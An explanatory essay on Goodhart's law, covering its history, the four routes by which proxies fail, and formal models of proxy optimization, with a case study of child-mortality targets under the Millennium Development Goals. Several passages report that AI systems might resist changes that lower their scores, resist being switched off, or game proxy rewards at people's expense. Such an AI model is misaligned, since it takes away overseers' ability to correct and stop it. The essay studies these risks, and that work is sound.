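# Performance measures that kept tracking real welfare under pressure, and what they show about Goodhart's law and AI

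## Goodhart's law and the prediction that AI will pull measures away from welfare

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark in 1975 about central banks and the money supply. Others have since applied it to school tests, crime figures and university audits, and AI researchers use it to explain how a system that scores well can still do harm.

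Suppose a woman wants to be healthier and buys a step counter. Her health is the *goal* (G). Her step count is the *proxy* (M), which she watches because she cannot measure her health directly. On a common scale, M = G + discrepancy, where the discrepancy is whatever changes the step count without changing her health. *Optimization pressure* is how hard someone works to raise the proxy and how freely they can choose their methods. If she glances at the count in the evening and takes the stairs a little more often, the pressure is light, and her steps and health probably rise together. If her insurer pays her for every day above 10,000 steps, she may walk more, or she may attach the counter to her dog, which raises the count without improving her health.

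The dog example is a small case of *Goodhart drift*, in which the proxy keeps improving while the goal stalls or gets worse. In *tracking*, the goal keeps improving along with the proxy. The insurer's money could lead to either, since many people would simply walk.

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern claimed

In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up the money in an economy) that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces Goodhart's own short account of what happened. He accepted that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 would have weakened the relationships anyway, but he noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever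 aggregate a country had targeted. So he told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

The observation is weaker evidence than it looks. A central bank that picks the steadiest-looking of several aggregates will often pick one that has been steady by luck, so the chosen aggregate would have become somewhat less steady even if nobody had tried to control anything. Goodhart's own explanation was that people adjust their behaviour when their incentives depend on a target. He added that the authorities, having set a target, want to show that they met it, and may hold back when they see the people they regulate manipulating the figure.

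Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, came to a similar view at about the same time from different evidence. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, quotes him as saying that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. In one case, in Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on their gains in test scores, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors had been teaching the answers to items on the final test. In Chicago, the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought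 they were right to, because jobs and money had long depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). Central Bank Online quotes her as saying, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

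These three statements differ in strength. Goodhart wrote that a regularity *tends to* collapse, which leaves room for exceptions, and he kept that wording three decades later in an article on European monetary policy (Goodhart, 2006). Campbell claimed that corruption grows with use, so a little-used indicator may stay uncorrupted and a heavily used one may still have some value. Strathern's sentence has no qualifier and, read literally, means that every targeted measure goes bad. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that nobody laid out these terms formally, and that readers have since stretched Goodhart's law until its meaning is perhaps no longer clear.

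### Four routes by which a proxy and its goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the mildest. Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects on its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model the discrepancy is random noise with a normal distribution. A very high M then usually reflects both a high G and a lucky draw of noise, so G falls predictably short of M. They regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also survivable, since in the same model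 a higher bar on M still brings a higher G on average. The result is disappointment, and the goal does not fall. (That comfort depends on the shape of the noise: *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a negative relation between M and G among the top scores when the discrepancy has heavier tails than the goal.)

With *extremal Goodhart*, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. *New paper* (2018), the paper's announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organization, again uses basketball as the example. Height predicts skill at basketball among people of ordinary size, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder, wore leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Nobody could have predicted his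 case from data on people of ordinary size. *Embedded Agency* therefore rates extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, which a competent statistician can correct for.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when the person in charge acts on the system and thereby breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, if someone uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills and builds a great many in one windy spot, the windmills will slow the wind. This can happen even if the map was accurate when it was made and no one has cheated. A cruder form is to write in a better number, as when a school raises its own marks.

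*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard example, a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. The regulator created the motive by paying for the proxy. A second party can also act without payment if it knows which number the regulator will select on, by arranging matters so that selecting on that number serves its own ends. In both cases, the damage occurs through one of the other three mechanisms, but someone causes it deliberately.

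Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that the importance of Goodhart's law depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. They thought artificial intelligence would add a great deal more of that power.

### Christiano's prediction

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned that worry into a forecast about whole societies in *What failure looks like* (2019). He disputed the common picture of a malicious machine that suddenly seizes power. The first half of the essay, "You get what you measure", doesn't assume that AI systems seek influence for themselves, which is the subject of the second half.

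In Christiano's example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is of little use for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano lists other pairs of goals: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime; raising reported life satisfaction versus helping people live good lives; and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing effective control over resources. The first goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and machine learning adds to its advantage because so much of machine learning consists of trying an enormous number of strategies and keeping whatever scores well.

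Christiano expects that people will want to use this power, so they will build proxies for what they care about. Companies will pursue profit as a stand-in for value to their customers. Police forces will try to reduce complaints and improve how safe people say they feel. This may go well for a time. Under continued pressure, he expects companies to end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces to hide their failures and suppress complaints.

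He expects people to recognize the problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses "for a while", but he thinks these efforts will eventually fail because the system will become too complex for people to understand. Repairing the proxies will then also depend on trial and error, and so on some system that optimizes an easily measured stand-in for a successful repair. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for some of this time.

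The forecast describes what would happen if nobody solves *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also granted that the tendency to favour measurable goals is a feature of current methods and not necessarily of AI in general.

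The essay gives little explanation of why society could not change course later. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) proposes five mechanisms. Actors who hold back from using AI lose ground to those who do not. The people who profit from AI lobby against restrictions. The statistics look good, so critics can point only to a vague unease. Human skills decay until nobody can take the work back. The AI systems themselves resist changes that would lower their scores. Several of these mechanisms would also operate, more weakly, around any official target that makes the people responsible for it look successful.

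### The objection from earlier computers

One early critic answered Christiano's argument with history. In 1947, the mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), which draws on Dantzig's own 1990 essay, describes how he then used it to plan his meals. He collected the data with some care and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next run prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up and settled for a common-sense diet.

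The critic argued that people usually apply a new tool to everything, quickly notice where it fails, and stop using it there. In 1950 someone might well have feared that computers would crowd out love, honour and justice, which can't be reduced to arithmetic. Since then, people have mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, and they still value the things that computers do not calculate.

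Dantzig's diet doesn't support the idea that proxies hold up under pressure, though, because his proxy failed immediately, by the extremal route. He came to no harm because he checked the diet before eating it, and because it takes no expertise to see what is wrong with 500 gallons of vinegar. The story supports the claim that people catch a bad proxy when the failure is obvious and comes before the damage.

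Commenters replied that the early algorithms only gave advice, which a person could ignore, so exploring what the method could do carried almost no risk. A learning system that acts on the world directly, they argued, can do something unexpected before anyone notices, and its mistakes are harder to spot than a recommendation to consume vinegar. Commenters also replied that Christiano's story concerns a world in which AI runs most of the economy (one imagined more than 90 per cent), and that there is no real historical precedent for this.

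If AI's scale means that no past case is comparable, then past successes of measurement can't undermine the forecast, but past failures can't support it either. The point about advice is more useful because we can check whether a person sees and understands the output before it takes effect.

Clarke, by contrast, treats some historical precedents as cautious evidence that a society can slide into a bad position and stay there. In one, Māori tribes in New Zealand sold land to the British for guns and tools. Each tribe gained by trading, since tribes without guns were devastated in the wars that followed, but together they lost much of their say over the country's future. Such precedents offer little evidence about measurement, however, since no targeted statistic played any part in the land sales. Clarke also suggested that others look for historical examples in which the mechanisms did not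 play out.

### What a counterexample has to show

A targeted measure is evidence against Goodhart's law only if people tried hard to improve it, had something to gain or lose, and had some choice about how to do it. A figure that a ministry publishes and nobody acts on is like Campbell's census: it isn't under that pressure, so its continued accuracy is not evidence against the law. Somebody, preferably with nothing to gain from the score, must also have measured the goal separately, because real improvement and skilful falsification look the same in the proxy. Both the proxy and the goal must have improved during the period of pressure. For the woman with the step counter, this would mean that an insurer paid her for her steps, a doctor with no stake in the payment tested her fitness, and both her step count and her fitness improved.

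Even when a measure and its goal improve together, work on the measure may not have caused the goal to improve. In a country that is growing richer and healthier, a health ministry could spend all its effort on making its figures look better and still see health improve along with them. A convincing case therefore also needs a comparison with places or periods in which nobody was under pressure to improve the measure, or at least evidence of how work on the measure led to the gain in the goal.

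Taken literally, Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions, so one measure that kept tracking welfare after it became a target is enough to refute it. Goodhart's own wording describes only a tendency, which a single exception doesn't refute. Testing it would require a list of targeted measures chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a count of how many kept tracking welfare. A handful of cases chosen because they succeeded can't provide that count, however strong the evidence for each one.

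Successes bear on Christiano's forecast less directly still. He already concedes that people can patch their proxies for a while, so a measure that stayed honest because alert human beings kept repairing it is just what he would expect to find at this stage. A measure that held for some other reason would trouble his argument more, for instance because cheating cost more than doing the work. What counts is the mechanism that held the measure in place, and whether it would still hold against an optimizer far more capable than a police department or a health ministry. (Experiments on AI systems trained against proxies bear on that second part.)

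Despite his pessimism, Campbell noted that a few American indicators, including the census and the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune to distortion even though some already influenced political decisions. He urged his colleagues to study the institutions that produced them.

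## Mathematical conditions under which optimizing a proxy still helps

Suppose an education ministry wants children to learn more and judges schools by test scores. Learning is the goal (G), the score is the proxy (M), and the discrepancy is luck, drilling on old papers and anything else that changes the score but not learning. In a simple model of optimization pressure, the ministry keeps only the schools that score above a threshold m, then raises m. The same model fits an engineer who tries thousands of designs and keeps the best scorers. If average learning among the schools that pass rises as m rises, the score is still tracking learning.

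### Light and heavy tails

A school with an extreme score taught its pupils an extreme amount, had an extreme discrepancy, or had a fair amount of both. Which explanation is most likely depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how fast large values become rare. Adult height has a light tail, so nobody is twice as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy tail, and some people own many thousands of times the average. In a power law, the standard example of a heavy tail, doubling a value makes it rarer by roughly the same factor however large it already was. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which has a light tail, each doubling makes it rarer by a much larger factor than the last.

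In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang analyze several combinations of distributions for the goal and the discrepancy, mostly assuming the two are independent. If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme goal, and the proxy becomes a better guide as selection gets stronger. If the goal has an upper limit and large discrepancies become exponentially rare, the average goal rises with the threshold and then levels off. If the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, the average goal rises, drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been without selection. No school can reach such a high threshold by teaching well, so those that pass do so because of a huge discrepancy, which is as likely at a bad school as at a good one.

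The shape of the tail of the discrepancy between a proxy and its goal can matter more than their overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.99 and a normally distributed discrepancy, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rules imply that the ministry could select about the top one in 50 billion before the correlation among the selected schools faded. If the discrepancy follows a power law, selecting anything narrower than the top 14 per cent may already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

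Even so, as long as the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selection can't lower the average value of the goal, because a school that teaches more always has at least as good a chance of passing as one that teaches less. At worst, the ministry wastes its effort and does no better than picking schools at random.

### Why a fading correlation can be harmless

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. It defines four outcomes based on what happens among the cases above the threshold as the threshold rises.

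| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and goal | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The maximum may be infinite, as for a normal distribution. Strictly, the condition for "no Goodhart" requires only a positive correlation. Many benign cases also have one at every finite threshold, so the important difference is whether the correlation fades. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one, so the power-law example above is strong in their terms and weak in the newer ones.

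The benign case is easy to mistake for a failure because the correlation between score and learning can fall sharply among top scorers even when selecting on the score still works. Suppose learning and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and learning is 0.71 across all schools, but only about 0.23 among the roughly one in 5,000 that score more than 5 points above average. Yet average learning in that group is 2.7 standard deviations above the overall mean. The correlation is weaker there because most of these schools score just above the threshold, so they differ little in score but still differ a good deal in learning. The score is no longer useful for ranking these schools, but it was very useful for finding them, and a higher threshold would select schools with even higher average learning.

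So the correlation between a proxy and its goal can fade without Goodhart drift, though some people use fading as the warning sign. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI models for legal reasoning, defines a "Goodhart Divergence Metric" as the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a recent stretch of training, and treats a fall towards zero as the sign that the reward signal has gone bad. But the correlation could also be low because both rewards have levelled off near their best and only noise is left. The paper also proposes comparing how much the proxy and the true reward have each gained since training began. This comes closer to testing whether optimizing the proxy helps, because it looks at the level of the true reward.

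### When light tails are not enough

With normal distributions the whole calculation fits in one line. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy, and c the covariance between them, which is negative if the discrepancy tends to be large where the goal is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, at a high threshold m, the average goal among the selected cases is approximately

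m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, so half the score of schools at the threshold comes from learning and half from the discrepancy. This is regressional Goodhart, so raising the threshold still selects better schools.

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is minus one quarter. Schools that score 4 points above average now have a discrepancy of about 5, and their pupils have learned about 1 point less than average. Raising the threshold selects worse and worse schools, without limit. Both distributions still have light tails, so light tails alone don't guarantee the benign outcome. The paper's main text excludes this case by assuming that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which keeps the fraction positive. The derivation in the appendix doesn't need that assumption.

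These numbers represent *effort substitution*, in which people neglect the unmeasured parts of a goal to improve the measured part. Teachers have a fixed number of hours. An hour of drilling on old papers raises the score but takes time from science or reading, so pupils learn less overall. Each extra point of discrepancy goes with a 0.375-point loss of learning and a 0.625-point rise in the score.

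Negative covariance can also help. If the best schools take in many children who test badly, scores will understate how well those schools teach. If c stays at −1.5 but learning varies more than the discrepancy (a = 4, b = 1), the fraction becomes 1.25, so learning rises faster than the score.

The sign of the fraction depends only on a + c, the covariance between the goal and the proxy. In the normal model, therefore, a proxy that starts out positively related to its goal never becomes harmful, however high the cutoff. Real targets sometimes do become harmful, but to get that result we have to suppose that pressure changes how schools behave. For example, a, b and c could be 1, 1 and 0 before the score matters, then move to 1, 4 and −1.5 once money depends on the score and drilling spreads. Selection from a fixed set of schools can't produce such a shift, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say that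 they have so far considered only settings with no adversary.

Dependence can do even more damage when the discrepancy has a heavy tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome, the goal can't go below zero, and the discrepancy tends to be larger where the goal is lower. The average goal among the selected cases then approaches zero as the threshold rises. In one version of the example, doubling the threshold cuts that average by three quarters. The fall is faster when the discrepancy has a *lighter* tail, which reverses the usual rule. This suggests that no rule about tails is safe without knowing how the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the average goal falls without limit even though the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so a check for ordinary bias would not reveal the problem.

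They also simulate a more concrete case, in which a system recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. The measure underestimates this drift. Although the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8 across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the system, the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while another version scored 56,539. They don't offer the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a feedback loop can create a gap between the measure and the goal.

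### Proxies that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models where a higher score comes from, which the additive model leaves out. It describes the world as a list of features. People want more of every feature, but each one uses up limited resources and has a minimum value. An optimizer is given a proxy that counts only some of the features, and it keeps improving that proxy for as long as the resources allow.

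They prove that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts. Its designers include advertising revenue and engagement quality in the proxy but leave out content diversity and community well-being, which are harder to measure. As the website optimizes the proxy, total utility (the overall value to people, here the sum of all four) rises, levels off and then falls. The same happened with every pair of features the researchers tried as the proxy.

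Having every omitted feature at its floor need not be a disaster, since the floor might be acceptable. A further theorem gives conditions under which optimization pushes utility below any given level. Moving far enough in any direction must be either infeasible or lead to low utility (the technical condition is *compactness*), and at least one omitted feature must have a low enough floor. Compactness is plausible where each feature has diminishing returns or takes steadily more resources to increase.

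The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It can hold while the proxy does no harm, because the floors may be high enough to prevent any. It also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can obviously fail in those cases too. He proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every best affordable state of the world keeps some omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state.
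- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every affordable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

His example has two nonnegative features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The best state within the limit has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. Maximizing x drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25, so utility ends at about 4.25 wherever it started.

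Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the start is x = 3 and y = 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is x = 2 and y = 2. Actual Balance holds only in the first case. Minimal Balance still holds in the second because a better state was available. A crude target is therefore more likely to help people who start far below what their resources allow.

At (2, 2) there are spare resources, so an optimizer that wastes nothing can raise x to 4 without touching y, and utility climbs from 4 to 6. After that, it has to take from y, at first four units of beauty for each unit of happiness, and more as it continues. Gaining the last quarter of a point on the proxy takes 2 points of beauty, and utility drops from 6 to 4.25.

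Neth finds Actual Balance plausible in general because he thinks the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. He also points out that the results concern the long run and that the model doesn't determine how soon the harm arrives.

### Ways out that the models allow

One remedy is to set higher minimums for the omitted features. If a law in Neth's example kept y at 2 or above, maximizing x would end at (4, 2) with a utility of 6, which is a gain from (2, 2) and no loss from (3, 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the omitted features do not change, and the proxy weighs the counted features as people do, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This remedy requires someone to identify and protect the omitted features, which may be many and partly unknown. Designers often omit a feature because it is hard to measure, but checking that it stays above a minimum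 may be easier than measuring it well enough to include it in a target.

Optimizing a proxy can also help if people stop early. In Neth's version, which he calls "chill optimization", they push on the proxy, watch whether life is getting better or worse overall, and stop when it gets worse. They don't have to measure utility exactly, but they do have to know whether it is rising or falling, and find out in time, which is difficult if the harm is delayed. They also need to know that the optimization caused the change, since a natural disaster can make things worse even while optimizing the proxy is helping. And they must be able to stop, which laws and institutions can prevent, as can an AI system that resists being switched off.

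People can also change the proxy as they go. In the example, once x reaches 4, a unit of resources adds four times as much utility when it goes to y, so the sensible next proxy is y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people keep switching to the features that currently matter most, they can guarantee steady improvement until the most important features matter equally. The guarantee assumes that the optimizer wastes nothing and works slowly relative to how fast people can react. If the optimizer may destroy a great deal of one feature for a tiny gain in another, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off at once. Neth objects that choosing the right proxy at every step requires knowing how much each feature matters at that moment, and anyone who knew that would hardly need a proxy. His objection applies to the guarantee, but cruder repairs may still help, and Christiano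 expects repairs of that kind to work for a while.

The last condition is a limit on how capable the optimizer is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an AI system with a fixed objective that scores outcomes. A robot that behaves randomly falls over and does little harm. A supremely capable robot with a badly specified objective may make the world unlivable for people. Between these extremes, a system with the right amount of limitation does better than its starting point, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In their model, the system starts from a set of harmless behaviours and maximizes λ × (expected proxy reward) minus a penalty for moving away from them, where λ stands for optimization pressure. They prove that however little information about people's real preferences a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some positive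 λ give a better expected result than the starting behaviours do.

The condition for this is mild. The starting behaviours all look equally good beforehand, but there must be a chance that some are actually better than others, so that even a faint hint is useful. The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It doesn't show that a designer's existing proxy is suitable or how to find λ, and the improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also show that full capability brings catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information, but this result needs a stronger assumption, that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except perhaps those in the same cluster. They name two practical ways to limit capability, keeping a system close to an earlier, safer version of itself and stopping its training early.

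These remedies would be easier to apply if someone knew where the turning point was. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know this in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write the goal down mathematically and so work out the tail of the discrepancy. They consider the harmful outcome a plausible default and want a firm limit on optimization. They argue for that default from plausibility, reasoning that a discrepancy that can grow in so many directions will probably grow in some of them.

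Where people can count results afterwards, as with deaths, they can see how large the discrepancy has been so far, but that is only a limited guide to the next step. In Neth's example, an observer who recorded both features, starting from (2, 2), would have seen the proxy and utility rise together from x = 2 to x = 4, with a quarter of a point left to go.

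## Child deaths as a target that counts the outcome itself

A count of child deaths leaves out less of what people care about than most proxies do. It is an *outcome measure*, which counts results, whereas a *process measure* counts steps taken, such as clinics built. A government can build clinics that save nobody, but the true number of child deaths can't fall unless more children survive or fewer are born. A government could still lower only the reported number, or save these children in ways that harm something outside the count.

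In 2000 the members of the United Nations adopted the Millennium Declaration, which led to eight Millennium Development Goals for 2015. Goal 4 was to cut the under-five mortality rate by two thirds from its 1990 level. The rate is the probability that a newborn dies before the age of five, usually given as deaths per 1,000 live births. (Despite its name, Goal 4 is a target for a proxy. The goal, in the sense used so far, is that children survive and grow up well.)

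If the rate falls by a constant proportion r each year, then after 25 years it is e^(−25r) times what it was. Setting that equal to one third gives r = ln 3 / 25 ≈ 0.044, the 4.4 per cent a year cited by Alkema and Ann (2011) in *Estimating the Under-Five Mortality Rate Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Time Series Model*. But by 2000, ten of the 25 years had passed and the world rate had fallen by only 2.0 per cent a year, from 93.5 in 1990 to 76.7, according to Sharrow, Hug and colleagues (2026) in *Global, regional, and national levels and trends*. Meeting the target from there would have taken 6.0 per cent a year. The rate actually fell by 3.9 per cent a year, to 42.9 in 2015, a cut of 54 per cent from 1990 instead of 67.

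### Counting deaths that nobody registered

Only about a third of countries, home to about a fifth of the world's young children, register births and deaths well enough to calculate the child mortality rate directly. Most other countries rely mainly on household surveys, above all the Demographic and Health Surveys, which began in 1984. There have been more than 400 of these surveys in over 90 countries, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. Each typically covers 5,000 to 30,000 households, and a country holds one roughly every five years.

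Interviewers visit a sample of households chosen to represent the country and take a *full birth history* from women of childbearing age. Each woman lists every child she has borne alive, with the date of birth, whether the child is still living and, if not, the age at death. Statisticians then split early childhood into age bands and work out the risk of dying in each. They can't just divide deaths by births, because some of the children are still under five and may yet die before that age. Suppose 3 per cent of babies die in the first month, 3 per cent of the survivors die before their first birthday, and 4 per cent of the remainder die before their fifth. The share who reach five is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.903, so the under-five death rate is about 97 per 1,000 live births.

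Mothers report births going back many years, so each new survey covers some of the same years as the last one, usually with different mothers. The results seldom agree exactly, because samples are limited, memories fade, and a mother who has died of AIDS can't report the child she may have infected. The UN Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation reconciles the results. Its model treats each observation as the true rate multiplied by an error, estimates how each type of source tends to err, and fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the rate. The main model for under-five mortality uses no other predictors, such as income or vaccination coverage. A ministry therefore can't lower its child mortality estimate by exaggerating its vaccination figures, which the same surveys also help check.

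The estimates can still change considerably. In 2010 the UN estimated the 2009 child mortality rate for developing countries at 66 per 1,000, but by 2015 new data and methods had lowered its estimate for 2009 to 58.

### Who collects the data and what they could gain

A mother has no obvious reason to hide a death for the sake of a UN target. The interviewers generally work for national statistical agencies, with training and technical support from ICF, an American company. Until 2025 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) provided most of the money. UNICEF leads the inter-agency group, whose other members are the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank and the UN Population Division. The group consults governments about their countries' estimates.

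Some of these people have a stake in the result. USAID paid for child health programmes as well as surveys, so it had a reason to want good news. UNICEF also runs such programmes, but it raises money by pointing to the children who are still dying, so it can benefit from either good or bad news. The arrangement is therefore somewhat short of a fully *independent check*, meaning a second measurement by people who gain nothing from the score.

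Survey data on child deaths is still much harder to manipulate than *administrative data*, figures compiled from the records of the organization whose work they describe. A health minister who wanted a better figure would have to corrupt thousands of interviews in people's homes, and then corrupt the next survey too, because it would ask other mothers about the same years. Researchers elsewhere can also get the data and redo the calculations. Wang, Liddell and Coates (2014) did so in *Global, regional, and national levels of neonatal, infant, and under-5 mortality*. They estimated 6.3 million deaths in 2013 and found that their global totals and the UN's had largely converged. Both teams rely heavily on the same surveys, though, so their agreement is better evidence that the statistical methods are sound than that the interviews are accurate.

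### Whether the target sped up the fall

McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, compared the pace of progress in 154 developing countries before and after the goals. They projected each country's earlier pace forward to 2015 and counted the gap between projected and estimated deaths as lives saved by faster progress. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline years. Their first baseline is 1990–2000. Their second, 1996–2001, is a harder test because progress was unusually slow in the early 1990s and people did not commonly refer to the goals until 2002.

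Average annual fall in under-five mortality, in per cent, with every country counting equally:

| Countries | 1990–2000 | 2000–2015 | Change | 1996–2001 | 2001–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 2.01 | 4.34 | +2.33 | 3.16 | 4.35 | +1.19 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.15 | 3.99 | +2.84 | 2.08 | 4.05 | +1.97 |
| Middle-income | 3.40 | 3.56 | +0.16 | 3.68 | 3.54 | −0.14 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.75 | 2.87 | −0.88 | 3.76 | 2.81 | −0.95 |

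Measured against the first baseline, the annual decline in child mortality sped up by more than 2 percentage points in low-income and African countries, and 17.3 million more children survived than if the old trend had continued. Against the second, the acceleration in low-income countries was about half as large, and 8.8 million more children survived. Africa accounts for nearly 80 per cent of those 8.8 million, so China and India did not drive the result. But only 12 of 48 African countries met the target.

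The paper discloses that McArthur had managed the UN project that drew up a plan for reaching the goals. It also states that it doesn't test whether the goals caused anything.

Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, looked for the year in which each indicator changed pace. The decline in under-five mortality sped up in 2000 or earlier, before the goals could have had any effect. McArthur and Rasmussen reply that the date of a turning point is the wrong thing to look for. Progress might pick up in 1995 after an unusually bad period, then settle at an unprecedented pace years later. Friedman's method would register only the first change. Friedman allows that the goals may have sustained an acceleration that had already begun, or may have started one in sub-Saharan Africa.

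Neither baseline shows what happens without a target, because a World Summit for Children had already set ten-year targets for children's health in 1990, according to Friedman's history of the goals. The comparison is at best between a weaker campaign and a stronger one.

The most favourable estimate has the same problem. *The impact of the worldwide Millennium Development Goals campaign* (Cha, 2017) projected each country's 1990s trend forward and attributed the difference to the campaign, which put sub-Saharan Africa 4.37 years ahead of that projection. This method also credits the campaign with the effects of everything else that changed after 2000, including new medicines and a commodity boom.

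Economic growth is the main rival explanation. French (2016), in *Did the Millennium Development Goals Change Trends in Child Mortality?*, attributes the acceleration to "a coincidental burst of economic growth" rather than to more healthcare or public health work. In a summary with the same title for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, he writes that public health spending and coverage of one childhood vaccine grew faster after 2000 in the 129 countries he studied, but that neither made child deaths fall. The measures he lists there include water, sanitation and vaccines, but not bed nets or HIV drugs, two of the main things donors paid for.

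Wang and colleagues find a much smaller role for income. In their model, a 10 per cent rise in income per person goes with a 1.4 per cent fall in under-five mortality. For growth alone to explain an acceleration of 2.33 points, incomes in poor countries would have had to grow about 16 percentage points a year faster than before, or about 8 points faster even on the harder baseline. Growth did not speed up by close to either amount. The calculation probably understates the effect of growth somewhat, because the model holds mothers' schooling fixed and growth helps to pay for schools.

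They also divide the fall in annual deaths between 1990 and 2013 among several factors. More schooling for mothers accounts for 2.4 million fewer deaths, higher incomes for about 0.9 million fewer, and a "secular trend" for 4.1 million fewer, while more births added 1.4 million. Income and education were also used to estimate mortality itself, so where surveys are sparse, some of their association with mortality may come from the method. The secular trend is whatever else changed over time across a region. It includes new vaccines, treated bed nets and HIV drugs, which a successful target would have helped to spread, so a large trend doesn't show that the target had no effect.

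In 23 developing countries, 12 of them in sub-Saharan Africa, child mortality fell faster after 2000 than income, schooling and the regional trend would predict. In another 17 it fell more slowly than predicted. The prediction assumes no HIV treatment, so donor-funded drugs probably explain much of the faster-than-predicted decline in the southern African countries. Wang and colleagues describe a role for the Millennium Declaration and the aid that followed as "plausible but not definitive".

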